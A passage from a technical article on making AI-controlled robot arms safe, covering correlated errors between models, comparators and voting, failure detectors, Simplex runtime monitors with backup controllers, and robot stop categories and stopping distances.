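Shared errors make the pair look better in everyday use because the models disagree less often. The comparator detects 16 errors made by only one model, instead of about 20, while errors made by both become 20 times as common. An engineer who chooses the pair that disagrees least may therefore choose the worse one. To tell which pair is better, the engineer also has to check a sample of the movements on which the models agreed.

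The comparator can detect some joint errors, because two wrong proposals can still differ. For example, A might propose gripping the casting too far to the left and B too far to the right. In the ImageNet test, the models gave the same wrong label in just over half of their joint errors. One in 500 is therefore an upper limit for missed errors from this cause.

Showing that joint errors are rare takes many trials. By the standard calculation that Littlewood and colleagues give, 99% confidence in a failure rate below one in 1,000 requires about 4,600 trials without a failure, and a rate below one in 10,000 requires about 46,000. If the picking cell handles 1,000 castings per shift, those trials would take nearly five shifts and about 46 shifts, respectively. A cautious engineer would restart the count after retraining either model.

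### From language models to robot models

Today's large neural networks also make common-cause errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared over 350 language models on two public leaderboards and a task of screening job applicants. On one leaderboard, when two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same answer 60% of the time. Random errors would match a third of the time on questions with three wrong options, and less often with more.

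Models with the same architecture or from the same provider made more similar errors. The larger and more accurate models also had highly correlated errors, even when they came from different companies and had different architectures, which is a concern for anyone buying a second model. One plausible reason is that better models have lost most of their individual weaknesses, so their remaining errors are on questions that are hard for all models. Some of the shared errors may also be mistakes in the answer key, since two good models would give the same correct answer and both be marked wrong.

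The 60% figure does not apply to robots. A test question has a few possible answers, but there are countless bad ways to grip a casting, so two unrelated errors would rarely match. The causes of correlated errors probably do apply, because many developers of VLA models rely on similar internet data and the same public collections of robot demonstrations. The picking cell's two models would probably have even more in common, because the builder would train both on recordings from the same cell. If those recordings contain no oily castings, neither model has learned to grip one.

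There is less direct evidence from robots. In *Benchmarking Vision-Language-Action Models on SO-101* (2026), all the tested models tended to repeat movements in a loop and grasp objects unsteadily, while their ability to recover varied a lot. This shows that different models share some weaknesses, but not that they fail at the same moment, which is what matters for a comparator.

Gupta (2026), in *How VLAs Fail Differently*, came closer to testing that by running two robot models on the same simulated pushing task with the same 200 random seeds. Diffusion Policy failed in 42% of the runs, often by moving smoothly and then stalling. VQ-BeT failed in 43.5%, typically with jerky, oscillating movements. These failures differ enough for a comparator to detect. But Gupta does not report the share of runs in which both models failed. It would be about 18% if the failures were independent, and could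 be as high as 42% if both models failed in the same runs. A builder can measure this share for any pair of models by starting both from the same positions and counting the runs in which both fail.

### One frozen camera, two wrong models

In the picking cell, both models receive the same camera images, so a single camera fault can mislead both. *Blackout vs. Freeze* (Suh, Han and colleagues, 2026) tested how a black or frozen camera image affects two VLA models, π0.5 and GR00T. Each model had one view of the scene and one from the robot's wrist.

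Both models did well in simulation while the cameras worked. With a black image from the wrist camera, π0.5 succeeded in 13.1% of the runs and GR00T in 12.2%. With a frozen image, neither succeeded in more than 3.6%. If both models were tested on the same runs, they must have failed together in at least 92.8% of the frozen-image runs, however different their designs are.

A frozen image is also harder to notice than a black one, because the movements look normal at first. For the first 20 steps, about one second at the simulation's rate, the commands pointed in almost exactly the same direction as with a working camera, with a cosine similarity of 0.99 to 1.00. Between steps 50 and 79, the similarity was around zero, so the direction was unrelated to the normal one. If the two models normally agree, a comparator detects no disagreement during that first second, in which the picking cell's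 arm can travel a metre.

It is unclear what the comparator would report after that, because Suh and colleagues compared each model with its own normal behaviour, not with the other model. If the two drift apart, the comparator will stop the arm late, and if they drift in the same direction, it may not stop the arm at all. With the wrist image frozen from the start, GR00T exceeded a joint's speed limit in 82.0% of the runs, and π0.5 pushed against something with more than 100 N for at least five steps in 36.0%. On a real arm, π0.5 put a block into a bowl in all ten trials with working cameras and in none of the trials with a black or frozen wrist camera.

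A second VLA model is an expensive and unreliable way to detect a frozen camera. Images from a working camera always contain a little random noise, so two identical images in a row are suspicious. A time stamp or frame counter from the camera makes this check more robust. Giving each model its own cameras would also help, as long as all the cameras take pictures at the same moment, but a failed lamp or dust cloud could still affect both sets.

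### Counting images instead of answers

Agreement is also weaker evidence when the answers come from the same image. If a model gives the same answer ten times for one image, there is still only one observation of the scene. *Not All Agreement Counts as Corroboration* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) builds this idea into a decision rule called PACT, which determines whether a robot working near people may proceed with an action, such as handing over an object.

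PACT requires a record of where each output came from. Outputs with a common origin, such as the same image, form a group. For each possible action, PACT keeps only the smallest amount of evidence that any member of the group provides, then adds up the groups:

evidence for an action = sum over all groups of the minimum within each group

Suppose two models use the same image and provide 8 and 6 units of evidence for gripping a casting from the left. PACT counts 6 units rather than the sum of 14. If a third output, based on a separate image, provides 5 units, the total is 11. PACT needs a record of each output's origin to do this. Jin and colleagues prove that no rule using only the output values can tell whether two identical outputs came from one image or two.

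Once the robot has a candidate action, PACT runs four checks in a fixed order, and the first one to fail determines the response.

| Check | Example of a failure | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Is the evidence about the current command? | The command has changed in the meantime | HOLD |
| Are the outputs valid? | An output is malformed or incomplete | FALLBACK |
| Is there an estimate of the risk? | The command is clear, but the risk estimate is missing | HOLD |
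| Do enough separate groups support the action? | All outputs agree, but too many share an origin | CONFIRM |

This view of the picking cell is useful because it ties each response to a reason. The cell falls back when an input is broken and requests confirmation when the models agree but have too little evidence.

In simulated handovers, Jin and colleagues constructed 2,400 cases in which three sources confidently agreed on the wrong action. PACT asked for confirmation in all 2,400, but would have approved every one without its last check. That check requires three groups of sources, and two of the three sources shared an origin, so they counted as one group. PACT would therefore have asked for confirmation whenever a confident, unanimous agreement reached this check, even if the agreement was correct. The test shows that the rule works as its designers intended, but not that it can tell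 correct agreement from incorrect agreement.

A fairer test leaves out those 2,400 cases. In that test, the average share of wrong decisions among the approved ones was 6.9% when outputs were grouped by origin and 12.5% when every output was counted separately. This advantage depends on how the system ranks its decisions. Before the four checks, PACT did best among the compared methods with its own ranking score but worst with several other scores.

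Jin and colleagues also used recordings from five cameras, with four prompts per image. Copying every answer up to eight times changed none of PACT's 720 responses for either of the two vision-language models they tested. On the larger model's outputs, however, PACT approved 47 correct actions and simple counting approved 48, and neither approved a wrong one. The tests were offline, so no robot acted on the decisions.

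The picking cell's two models use the same images, so PACT would put them in one group and give no extra credit when they agree. This is too strict if the goal is to catch errors of interpretation, because ResNet and VGG also used the same photographs, and ResNet was still right more often when VGG agreed. A second model can catch mistakes in how the first one interprets an image, but it has no information about anything the image doesn't show. Agreement between the picking cell's models is therefore some evidence that they have identified the casting correctly, but almost none that the camera is working or that nothing stands behind the casting.

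### Watching one model instead of comparing two

A detector that monitors a single VLA model for signs of failure is an alternative to running a second model, and it needs less computation. *SAFE* (2025) describes a small network that uses a VLA model's internal signals to compute a score for how likely the current attempt is to fail. Its developers trained it on recorded successes and failures. Computing each score takes less than a millisecond.

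The standard measure of such detectors is ROC-AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen failure gets a higher score than a randomly chosen success. Random guessing scores 50%. On simulated tasks it had not been trained on, the better version of SAFE averaged 78%. Proposals can also be compared without a second model, by drawing ten from the same model and measuring how much they differ. This method scored about 71% and made the VLA model 1.5 to 2.2 times slower.

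A score of 78% is useful but far from good enough for automatic stops. A detector at that level might, for example, catch 70% of failures while also stopping 30% of successful attempts. If 1% of attempts fail, only about one stop in 43 would be justified. To limit false alarms, SAFE sets its alarm threshold with a statistical method that caps the share of successful attempts that trigger one. A lower cap means more missed failures, and the cap is only guaranteed to hold if the robot's working conditions resemble those in the calibration data.

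The timing of a failure warning matters as well as its accuracy. Rogers, Lin and Brown found in *Do VLAs Know They Will Fail?* (2026) that the internal signals of the VLA model OpenVLA can predict a failure before the robot reaches a state from which it cannot recover, which leaves time to stop the robot or correct its actions.

Detectors perform worse, however, when factory conditions change. In *SAFECAST*, Rajaprakash, Prajapati and colleagues (2026) tested SAFE with clutter, new objects, different lighting and reworded instructions. They used the F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of alarms that are right with the share of failures caught. On a real robot controlled by the VLA model π0, SAFE scored 0.41. Their version, which also learns from deliberately altered scenes and instructions, scored 0.54. Predicting failure every time would have scored 0.73, because more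 than half of the attempts failed. With another model, π0-FAST, the improved detector scored 0.81, compared with 0.77 for predicting failure every time. A builder should therefore test a detector with the model and in the cell where it will be used.

Some detectors, such as Gupta's monitor, analyse only the commands a model outputs and don't need access to its internals. The best warning sign was how often a command reversed direction, with an ROC-AUC of 0.93 for VQ-BeT, 0.79 for Diffusion Policy and 0.91 for a third model, ACT. Speed-limit violations were poor predictors of failure, at 0.41 to 0.69. An arm can fail at its task without moving too fast, though speed limits are still essential for reducing harm.

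These results come from simulation, and Gupta calculated the reversal rate over whole runs, so they don't show how early a warning would come. Gupta acknowledges that the method also misses smooth movements towards the wrong object. If a second model chose the right casting, a comparator that checks goals would detect that mistake. A reversal monitor could catch two models that keep reversing together, which a comparator would miss. The picking cell could use both, since the monitor needs only about 13 microseconds per step.

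## Which controller may act after a disagreement

When two models disagree, a control system can't tell from their proposals alone which one is wrong. Both may be right, as with the two ways around the post, or both may be wrong. The published rates from the ImageNet test of ResNet and VGG imply that when the two classifiers disagreed, ResNet was right 38% of the time, VGG was right 21% of the time, and neither was right the other 41%. Always following ResNet, the better model, after a disagreement would therefore have been wrong 62% of the time. To choose well, a control system needs information that the two proposals don't contain, such as a third opinion or a separate calculation of which movements are safe.

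### Simple rules on the post and on a conveyor

The post example, in which model A steers left and model B steers right, is a fair test of any rule because both proposals are good. A rule must also work when one proposal is dangerous, and the dangerous proposal is not always the faster one.

Suppose the gripper has just closed on a casting on a conveyor belt moving at 0.5 m/s. The arm needs one second to lift the casting clear. Until then it has to keep up with the belt, because another casting follows 12 cm behind. Model A correctly commands 0.5 m/s along the belt, while model B commands 0.2 m/s. The difference of 0.3 m/s exceeds the threshold, so the comparator reports a disagreement. The table shows the result of each of five rules. Times are counted from the moment the rule takes effect, and the arm slows down at its usual braking rate.

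| Rule | Post: both routes are safe | Conveyor: the slower command is dangerous |
|---|---|---|
| Follow model A, the primary model | Passes on the left | Keeps up with the belt |
| Take the slower command | Undecided, since the speeds are equal | Collision after about 0.5 s |
| Average the two commands | Hits the post | Collision after about 0.8 s |
| Add a third model and vote | Passes if two models choose the same side | Keeps up if the third model agrees with A |
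| Hand over to a backup that brakes the arm | Needless stop | Collision after about 0.3 s, unless the belt stops too |

Following the primary model works in both cases, but only because A is right about the belt. With B as the primary model, the castings would collide. The rule also makes the comparator useless for catching errors, since the arm does what it would have done without a second model. The rule suits a builder who wants model B only as a spare.

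Taking the slower command is usually safe near a person because a slower arm hits less hard, but on the conveyor it causes the collision. At the post, the two commands have the same speed, so the rule can't choose between them. Tiny fluctuations in the computed speeds could then make it pick the left-hand route in one cycle and the right-hand route in the next. The sideways movements would cancel out, with the same result as averaging.

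Choosing the most cautious output works better for judging what is in the cell than for choosing movements. If any of several image models reports a person, the system can treat the person as present and accept some extra false stops. *Reliability Characterization for N-version Object Detection* (2026) examined trios of object detectors under three rules, which keep a detection if any model reports it, if a majority does, or only if all do. Models that compensated for each other's errors helped most under the "any" and "majority" rules. Models with similar architectures added little under those two rules because they tended to make the same errors and the same correct detections.

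### What a third model adds

With a third model, two models can outvote one that is wrong. But a majority requires at least two matching proposals, and robot tasks often have many good answers. *LEAP* (Fan, Hu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a mug, which a robot can grasp by the handle or the rim and lift along many paths. Suppose the casting can pass the post on the left, on the right or above, and each model picks one of these routes at random. Two models will disagree two-thirds of the time. Three models will all differ 22% of the time, which leaves no majority.

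Voting on each number in a movement command separately can be worse than having no majority. Such votes commonly take the middle value. If three models propose passing a post on the left, on the right and over the top, the middle sideways and upward speeds are both zero, so the arm drives straight into the post even though all three routes were safe. A voter for robot movements therefore has to select one complete proposal.

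The effect on safety depends on how many errors the models share. Suppose that, for each casting, a model proposes an unsafe movement with probability p = 0.001, and that a share b = 0.1 of these errors is common to all the models. Reliability engineers use the same split for hardware. *Common Cause Failures in Safety Instrumented Systems* (Hauge, Hoem and colleagues, 2015) divides a component's failure rate into a common part and an independent part, and calls the common share the beta factor.

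Common errors occur with probability bp, and they pass any comparison because the models agree. Each model also makes errors of its own with probability (1 − b)p, so two particular models both do so with probability ((1 − b)p)². A trio contains three such pairs. The probability of an unsafe movement is therefore about

move only if both models agree: bp + ((1 − b)p)² = 0.0001 + 0.00000081

move if two out of three agree: bp + 3((1 − b)p)² = 0.0001 + 0.00000243

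Adding a second model cuts the probability of an unsafe movement from 1 in 1,000 to roughly 1 in 10,000. Adding a third leaves it about the same, because nearly all the remaining risk comes from the term bp, which is the same in both lines.

The third model reduces the number of stops. With two models, any error by only one of them causes a disagreement, which happens on about 2(1 − b)p = 0.0018 of the castings, or nearly two per shift of 1,000. With three models, the other two outvote the wrong one and the arm keeps working. This improves production but not safety, though a builder who wants fewer interruptions may find it worth the extra computer.

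This arithmetic assumes, among other things, that any two separate errors match, which is how the squared terms count them. Two bad grips will usually differ enough for the comparator to detect, so the result is slightly too pessimistic, but the squared terms are under 3% of the total.

It matters more whether a common error really affects all three models. Let bp now be the probability that two particular models share an error, and let t be the fraction of those errors that also affect the third model. All three then err together with probability t × bp, and each of the three pairs errs without the third model with probability (1 − t) × bp. In total, the vote lets through

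t × bp + 3(1 − t) × bp = (3 − 2t) × bp

If t is 1, this is bp, as before. If half of the shared errors do not affect the third model, it is 2bp, or 2 in 10,000, so the trio is half as safe as the pair. *Simplified formulae for complex architectures* (2025), from the Dutch engineering society KIVI, likewise uses a common-cause term for hardware that is twice as large when two of three channels must agree to stop the machine as when either of two can stop it. SINTEF's *Use of the PDS method for railway applications* also applies a correction factor that depends on the voting arrangement.

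The value of b is the weakest assumption. Hauge and colleagues reviewed some 12,000 maintenance notifications from six Norwegian oil and gas installations. They estimated that 11% to 20% of failures in valves, detectors and other safety equipment had a common cause, compared with handbook values of 5% to 7%. Two AI models that learn from the same recordings and receive the same images probably share more errors than two valves do. If b is 0.5, both arrangements let through about 5 unsafe movements in 10,000, which is still half as many as a single model would let through.

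### Votes in practice

In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated Knight and Leveson's missile-defence experiment with AI coding agents instead of students. The 48 programs that passed the entry tests each ran on the same one million test cases. At least two programs failed together in 429 cases, compared with about 115 expected if failures were independent. Ron and colleagues also calculated the results of majority voting for every possible trio of programs. A single program failed 387 times on average, compared with 131 for a trio. The worst program failed 10,469 times, while the worst trio failed 419 times.

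One very unreliable program accounts for more than half of the average of 387 failures, so the apparent threefold improvement is mostly due to that program. The other 47 averaged about 173 failures, and the trios' 131 is only a quarter below that. Voting thus protects very well against one bad member but only modestly against ordinary mistakes. The most frequent mistake was to compute the circle through three points when the task required the smallest circle that encloses them. Programs from several agents made this mistake, in all three programming languages. If two members of a trio make the same mistake, they outvote the one that is right.

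A majority vote can do worse than its best member. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 language models answered 84.3% of legal questions correctly, while the best single model reached 90.5%. Models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one model had the right answer, but voting could not identify which one. Wrong robot movements match less often than wrong test answers, but a builder with one clearly better model should still hesitate before letting two weaker ones overrule it.

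Three runs of the same model are no substitute for three different models. *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents* (2026) reports tests in which language models approved or rejected items with known answers. When the votes were repeated random samples from one model, the typical correlation between them was close to 1, and a majority vote of three was barely better than a single answer.

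### The Simplex architecture

All the voting rules choose among AI proposals, so a shared error defeats them. The Simplex architecture, which the computer scientist Lui Sha pioneered, avoids the comparison altogether. Engineers originally used it to try out new, complex controllers on systems where a failure would be dangerous. It has three parts: a high-performance controller that nobody has verified, a simple backup controller that engineers have verified, and a monitor that switches between them. In each control cycle, the system goes through these steps:

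1. The high-performance controller, here an AI model, proposes a command.
2. The monitor predicts the robot's position and speed after that command.
3. The monitor checks whether the backup controller could still keep the robot safe from there.
4. If it could, the robot carries out the command. If it could not, the backup controller takes over immediately.

In the last step, the monitor switches before the robot reaches a dangerous state. The method works because the robot is then still in a state that the previous cycle's check found to be recoverable.

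The backup controller's region of attraction is the set of all states from which the controller brings the robot to its target state, such as standstill or a balanced position. A state is safely recoverable only if the robot also stays within its limits on the way there.

In the picking cell, the simplest backup controller brakes the arm. At an even 2.5 m/s², it needs v²/5 metres to stop from speed v. If the casting is heading straight for the post at a distance s, the state is recoverable as long as

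v²/5 < s

At 1.0 m/s, the arm needs 0.2 m to brake. It travels another 0.1 m while carrying out the next command, so the monitor must reject that command if the arm is less than 0.3 m from the post. At 0.5 m/s, the limit is 0.1 m. The monitor always allows the arm to pass the post on either side, because braking along either route would not cause a collision.

A real arm has several joints, and no short formula describes all its recoverable states. A practical alternative is to add a braking movement to the end of each proposed movement and simulate the two together. If the simulation shows no collision or overloaded joint, the arm carries out the proposal and the system stores the braking movement. Otherwise, the arm carries out the braking movement from the previous cycle, which has already passed the check. If the arm starts with a safe way to stop, it always has one, however bad the AI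 model's next proposal is.

Nesti, Salamini and colleagues (2025), in *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety*, built two working systems. In one, a small neural network balances a pole on a rotating arm, with a conventional controller as the backup. They approximated the region of attraction with an ellipsoid and calculated an index that is 0 when the pole is balanced and 1 at the ellipsoid's edge. After a strong push, the network began to lose control of the pole. A monitor switched to the backup, which steadied the pole, and the network then resumed control.

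Nesti and colleagues checked only the current state, without the prediction step. They argued that the ellipsoid was much smaller than the true region, and the omission caused no failures in their tests. They also had little time to spare, since their slowest cycle took 3.98 ms of the 4 ms available. They advise other designers to account for the prediction, and omitting it on an arm carrying 10 kg would be reckless.

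Their other system is a wheeled rover that drives down a corridor. Its monitor uses only laser distance measurements, so a camera fault cannot affect it. As the rover approaches an obstacle, the monitor caps its speed at 1.5 m/s, then at 1.0 m/s, and finally stops it. When Nesti and colleagues threw a cardboard box in front of the rover, the monitor triggered a stop within 100 ms. When they doubled the network's speed commands to imitate a cyberattack, the speed caps were sufficient, and the rover finished the course without a safety stop.

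Interest in Simplex has grown because AI models are so hard to verify. Fraunhofer's *Cognitive robotics and new safety technologies for human robot collaboration* reports that engineers cannot yet prove AI-generated movements safe under the relevant standards, so Fraunhofer's researchers monitor the space around the robot separately. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues, 2026) proposes Simplex as the runtime safety layer for machines that use large AI models, including VLA models, but the paper is a research agenda and does not present a tested design.

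### Switching back without chattering

If the system uses the same boundary to switch in both directions, it can chatter, or switch back and forth rapidly. The backup controller brings the robot just inside the boundary, the AI model takes over and pushes it out again, and the backup takes over again. At ten decisions per second, the picking cell could change controllers every 0.1 s, which would shake the casting and wear out the joints.

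The usual remedy is hysteresis, a stricter condition for switching back than for switching away. Nesti and colleagues' backup takes over when the index reaches 1 and keeps control until the index falls below 0.1. Blending the two controllers' commands near the boundary would also smooth the change, but it brings back the problem with averages.

A system that switches controllers when its models disagree needs a similar precaution. After the needless stop at the post, the models receive almost the same images as before. If their outputs are repeatable, model A will again propose going left and model B going right, and an arm that waits for agreement will never restart. If the outputs vary randomly, the models may agree for a moment, then disagree again and stop the arm a few centimetres further on. It is better to check one of the two routes separately and, if it is clear, keep to it until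 the casting is past the post.

*Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues, 2026) extends Simplex to several backup controllers. Its mobile robot follows a path and must stay within 1 m of it. Slower backups can recover the robot from more states, but faster ones usually return it to the path sooner. The AI model keeps control as long as at least one backup could recover the robot from the predicted state. During a recovery, the system may switch to a backup with a shorter maximum recovery time but not a longer one, which prevents rapid switching back and forth between backups. The AI model regains control only when the robot is well inside a small region around the path.

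Jäger and colleagues tested this by introducing faults, such as reversed steering. In 4,000 simulated runs in which the robot moved exactly as their equations predicted, looking one control step (0.05 s) ahead kept it within the limit, and it strayed by at most 0.98 m. On the real robot, the same setting let it stray by up to 11.4 m. Looking ten steps ahead kept the robot within the limit when either backup was used alone, but with both it exceeded the limit three times, straying by up to 1.11 m. Only looking 15 steps (0.75 s) ahead kept the robot within the limit in every configuration, with a maximum of 0.68 m.

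A neural network that had learned from a human driver steered the robot along an urban track with a 12-step lookahead. In three runs, the robot strayed at most 0.41 m, and a backup intervened about once per run for roughly a second.

The proof behind a Simplex system therefore covers only the modelled robot, and the real one may slip, respond late or carry a heavier load. Predicting further ahead compensates for this but can force the arm to slow down near obstacles. With the arm at full speed, if the picking cell's monitor predicted 0.75 s ahead, it would reject any command that kept the casting moving toward the post when the two were less than 0.95 m apart. An arm that needs to work 0.6 m from the post would have to slow down. Measuring how the real arm brakes with a 10 kg casting would probably allow a much shorter prediction.

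### Backups that intervene too often

A backup controller that brakes whenever there is doubt is safe but unproductive. Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Synergistic Simplex* by making an AI driver overlook a stationary obstacle in a driving simulator. When the obstacle was in the car's own lane, the AI driver hit it in all ten runs. With a separate laser-based safety layer, the car stopped in time in all ten.

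The older version of the safety layer often braked unnecessarily for obstacles in the next lane, and the car finished only one route in ten. Bansal and colleagues' version also used the AI model's estimate of the lane boundaries, so it could release the throttle instead of braking when an obstacle was outside the car's lane. With this version, the car finished seven routes in ten, still without a collision.

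Letting the safety layer use AI output is risky because an AI error could disable the protection against that error. Bansal and colleagues prove that their system keeps its original guarantee if the AI output it uses is independent of the function that the safety layer guards. Lane detection is independent in this sense because obstacle detection does not use its result, but an earlier processing step that feeds obstacle detection is not. In their test, though, one neural network detected both lanes and obstacles from the same sensors. A bad image could corrupt both outputs, and the guarantee does not cover that case.

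In a separate simulation, the safety layer also sent the planner the limit its proposal had violated and requested a new proposal before braking. The car completed 29 of 39 runs with an obstacle in its lane. The picking cell could do the same, but a new proposal takes 0.1 s, so at full speed the monitor would have to reject the original proposal 0.4 m from the post instead of 0.3 m.

The study closest to the picking cell is a project by the German research institute Fraunhofer IKS for Hitachi. Fraunhofer IKS's *Safety Architecture for AI Components in Production* describes a simulated arm that moves a workpiece to a target while a person enters its workspace in various ways. The arm's AI controller had learned by trial and error. Kreutz, Beck and colleagues (2026) explain the method in *Architectural Mitigation of Control AI Risk Factors for Safe Human-Robot-Collaboration*. It starts with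 a systematic search for ways the AI could fail and derives protective measures from them. Together, these measures form an "AI Safety Envelope" around the controller.

In 10,000 simulated scenarios, each measure increased the share that ended safely, and the full envelope did better than any single measure. It also intervened in some scenarios that the AI controller would have completed safely. Fraunhofer IKS considers the loss of productivity acceptable but gives no figure for it, so the result doesn't show whether an envelope causes fewer needless stops than a comparator would.

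### Disagreement or predicted danger

A comparator checks whether two proposals differ, while a Simplex monitor checks the predicted result of one, so they fail in different situations. If the models choose opposite sides of the post, the comparator stops the arm needlessly and the monitor lets it pass. If both models steer into the post, the comparator finds no difference, but the monitor brakes if its sensors detect the post. If one model chooses the wrong casting, or a grip that will slip on an oily one, the monitor may calculate plenty of clearance and let the arm continue, and only the comparator might catch the error.

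For dangers that the system can calculate, adding a monitor is better than adding a third model. With the earlier figures, two agreeing models let through about 1 unsafe movement in 10,000. If a monitor with its own laser scanner catches nine out of ten of these, about 1 in 100,000 remains. Adding more models that share the same errors cannot achieve that. A monitor that relies on the models' cameras may do much worse, because a frozen image can cause it to fail too.

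The monitor is also easier to maintain. Retraining either AI model changes how often the two disagree and how often they share an error, so engineers have to measure both again, but it doesn't change the arm's stopping distance. In principle, the safety argument can rest on the monitor and the backup alone, whatever model makes the proposals. *Generator-Independent Runtime Assurance under Partial Observation* (2026) cautions that this independence from the model holds only under certain conditions, and that a common way of certifying such systems violates them. Engineers should therefore not assume that a monitor tested with one model will work equally well with the next.

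Combining the two methods makes sense when some serious errors are easy to calculate and others are not, as in the picking cell. Predicted danger should then trigger the backup controller immediately, even if the models agree. A disagreement without predicted danger is weaker evidence, and most such alarms may be false, so it justifies a milder response, such as slowing the arm while the system requests new proposals or stopping it before it grips a doubtful casting. If every serious error is easy to calculate, the comparator mostly adds false stops. If no serious error is easy to calculate, a comparator or a failure detector is the only automatic protection, and any errors it misses reach the arm.

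On the conveyor, a backup controller that can only brake the arm has no safe response once the gripper has closed on a moving casting, because the next casting will run into the arm. That state lies outside the backup's region of attraction even when both models work perfectly, so a correct monitor would prevent the arm from picking anything from a moving belt. To allow such picks, the engineer has to let the backup controller stop the belt too and include the belt's stopping distance in the calculation.

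## What counts as a safe state for a robot

A robot is in a safe state when the risk stays acceptable without further action. The robot must be still or moving too slowly to injure anyone, and its load must stay in place even if the electricity or compressed air fails. The process, such as a weld or a conveyor that brings more parts, must also be safe to pause. Stopping the robot is therefore not always enough, because an arm that stops over a moving conveyor leaves its casting in the way of the next one.

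The words "without further action" make the definition strict. If a gripper can hold a casting for only 30 s after a power failure, the arm is not in a safe state, although it has 30 s to reach one.

### Stop categories and kinds of stop

Robot makers sort stops into three categories from IEC 60204-1, the standard for the electrical equipment of machines. The categories differ in when the motors lose power.

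| | Motor power | Brakes | Path | Gripper |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Category 0 | Off at once | Close at once and do most of the braking | The arm may leave its path | May lose power at once |
| Category 1 | On until the arm stands still, then off | Close at the end | Close to the planned path | May lose power at the end |
| Category 2 | Stays on | May stay open while the motors hold the arm | Close to the planned path | Normally keeps power |
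| Monitored standstill (follows a category 2 stop) | On, but the safety controller cuts it if the arm moves | Close if the power goes off | No movement | Normally keeps power |

Springs usually close a robot's brakes when the power goes off, which keeps the arm from sagging. The gripper's safe state is a separate decision, because cutting power to the arm may or may not cut the gripper's electricity or air. A gripper held shut by a spring keeps hold of the part in every kind of stop, while one that needs air to stay shut may drop it.

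The terms emergency stop, protective stop and normal stop describe why a robot stops. A person triggers an emergency stop, typically with a red button. It must be category 0 or 1, so the motors always end up without power. A safeguard, such as a gate switch or laser scanner, triggers a protective stop, which can be any of the three categories. A category 2 protective stop needs monitored standstill, because only the motors and their control software keep the arm in place. A normal stop is an ordinary command from the task controller, for example at the end of a job. It usually leaves the power on and the gripper as it was, and nobody relies on it to prevent injury. A stop by the picking cell's comparator is also a normal stop, unless the builder has designed the comparator as a safety function.

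### How long a real arm takes to stop

The IRB 1200-7/0.7 is a small arm that carries up to 7 kg and reaches 0.7 m. ABB's *Product specification* (2021) gives its stopping times at full speed, full reach and full load, with only one axis moving in each test.

| Axis | Category 0 | Category 1 | Main power failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (base) | 0.23 s | 0.43 s | 0.25 s |
| 2 (shoulder) | 0.24 s | 0.40 s | 0.22 s |
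| 3 (elbow) | 0.21 s | 0.40 s | 0.31 s |

A robot can move a considerable distance while stopping. For the base axis of an IRB 1200, ABB lists a stopping angle of 36 degrees for a category 0 stop and 75 degrees for a category 1 stop. A point 0.7 m from the axis would travel 0.44 m and 0.92 m, respectively.

Cutting the power is clearly the faster way to stop this arm, but that isn't true of every robot. ABB's *Product specification* (2022) for another arm, the CRB 1300, states that category 0 is "not necessarily the worst case", which implies that it sometimes is. Which category is worse depends on load, speed, application and wear. In a category 0 stop, the motors can't help slow the arm, and many robot brakes are meant mainly to hold a stationary arm. Weak brakes can take longer than powered motors to stop a heavy load moving downwards. In a category 1 stop, the motors slow the arm, but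 the control software may limit the deceleration to keep the arm on its path and protect the gears.

Category 0 stopping distances are also less predictable. According to ABB's *Product specification* (2023) for the IRB 1090, they vary with the individual brakes and the friction in the joints. Yaskawa's *MH24 Operating And Maintenance Manual* gives only mean values for category 0, so some stops will exceed them. It also recommends checking the distance once a year because repeated stops wear the brakes. If the picking cell's brakes alone stopped the arm in 0.2 m when new, losing 30% of their braking force would lengthen that to 0.29 m. Doosan Robotics' *Measurement Methods and Conditions* notes that when two joints have parallel axes, forcing one to stop can make the other slip.

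Manufacturers usually measure stopping time and distance at 33%, 66% and 100% of the maximum speed, load and reach, because all three affect the results. Speed has the largest effect. With constant braking at 2.5 m/s², the picking cell's arm stops in 0.4 s and 20 cm from 1.0 m/s, in 0.2 s and 5 cm from 0.5 m/s, and in 0.1 s and just over 1 cm from 0.25 m/s. The effect of the load depends on what limits the braking. If the arm's moving parts act like 20 kg at the gripper and the braking force is fixed, the arm stops from 1.0 m/s in 20 cm with a 10 kg casting and in 13 cm without one. If the software fixes the deceleration instead, as it can in a category 1 stop, the casting doesn't change the distance.

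An engineer who copies these figures from a data sheet should add a margin. ABB warns that a stop can take longer when several axes are moving, and that an accelerating axis keeps accelerating during the delay before braking starts. With a delay of 0.05 s and an acceleration of 2.5 m/s², the arm gains another 0.125 m/s. Doosan Robotics measures stopping time from the stop signal, so its figures leave out the time a comparator needs to report a disagreement.

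### When a stopped arm is still dangerous

If the picking cell's arm presses somebody's hand against a fixture and stops there, the hand stays trapped. After a category 0 or 1 stop, the brakes also lock the arm in place. To free the hand, the arm must back away slightly or a colleague must release the brakes manually. Backing away could trap someone on the arm's other side, so the arm should move only a few centimetres, slowly and with a force limit.

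Thumm, Balletshofer and colleagues (2024), in *A General Safety Framework for Autonomous Manipulation in Human Environments*, explain how the ISO rules treat such contacts. In a constrained contact the robot clamps the person, while in an unconstrained one the person can move away. The force peaks in the first 0.5 s of a contact, and after that the steady clamping force must stay below the pain threshold. For a clamped hand, Thumm and colleagues use energy limits of 0.49 J for a blunt surface and 0.02 J for an edge.

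The picking cell's 10 kg casting has a kinetic energy of 5 J at 1.0 m/s. Ignoring the arm's mass, the casting must move at 0.31 m/s or less to meet the blunt limit and at about 0.06 m/s or less to meet the limit for an edge. At the usual reduced speed of 250 mm/s it still has 0.31 J, more than 15 times the limit for an edge, so slowing to that speed is not enough to make contact with a sharp-edged casting safe.

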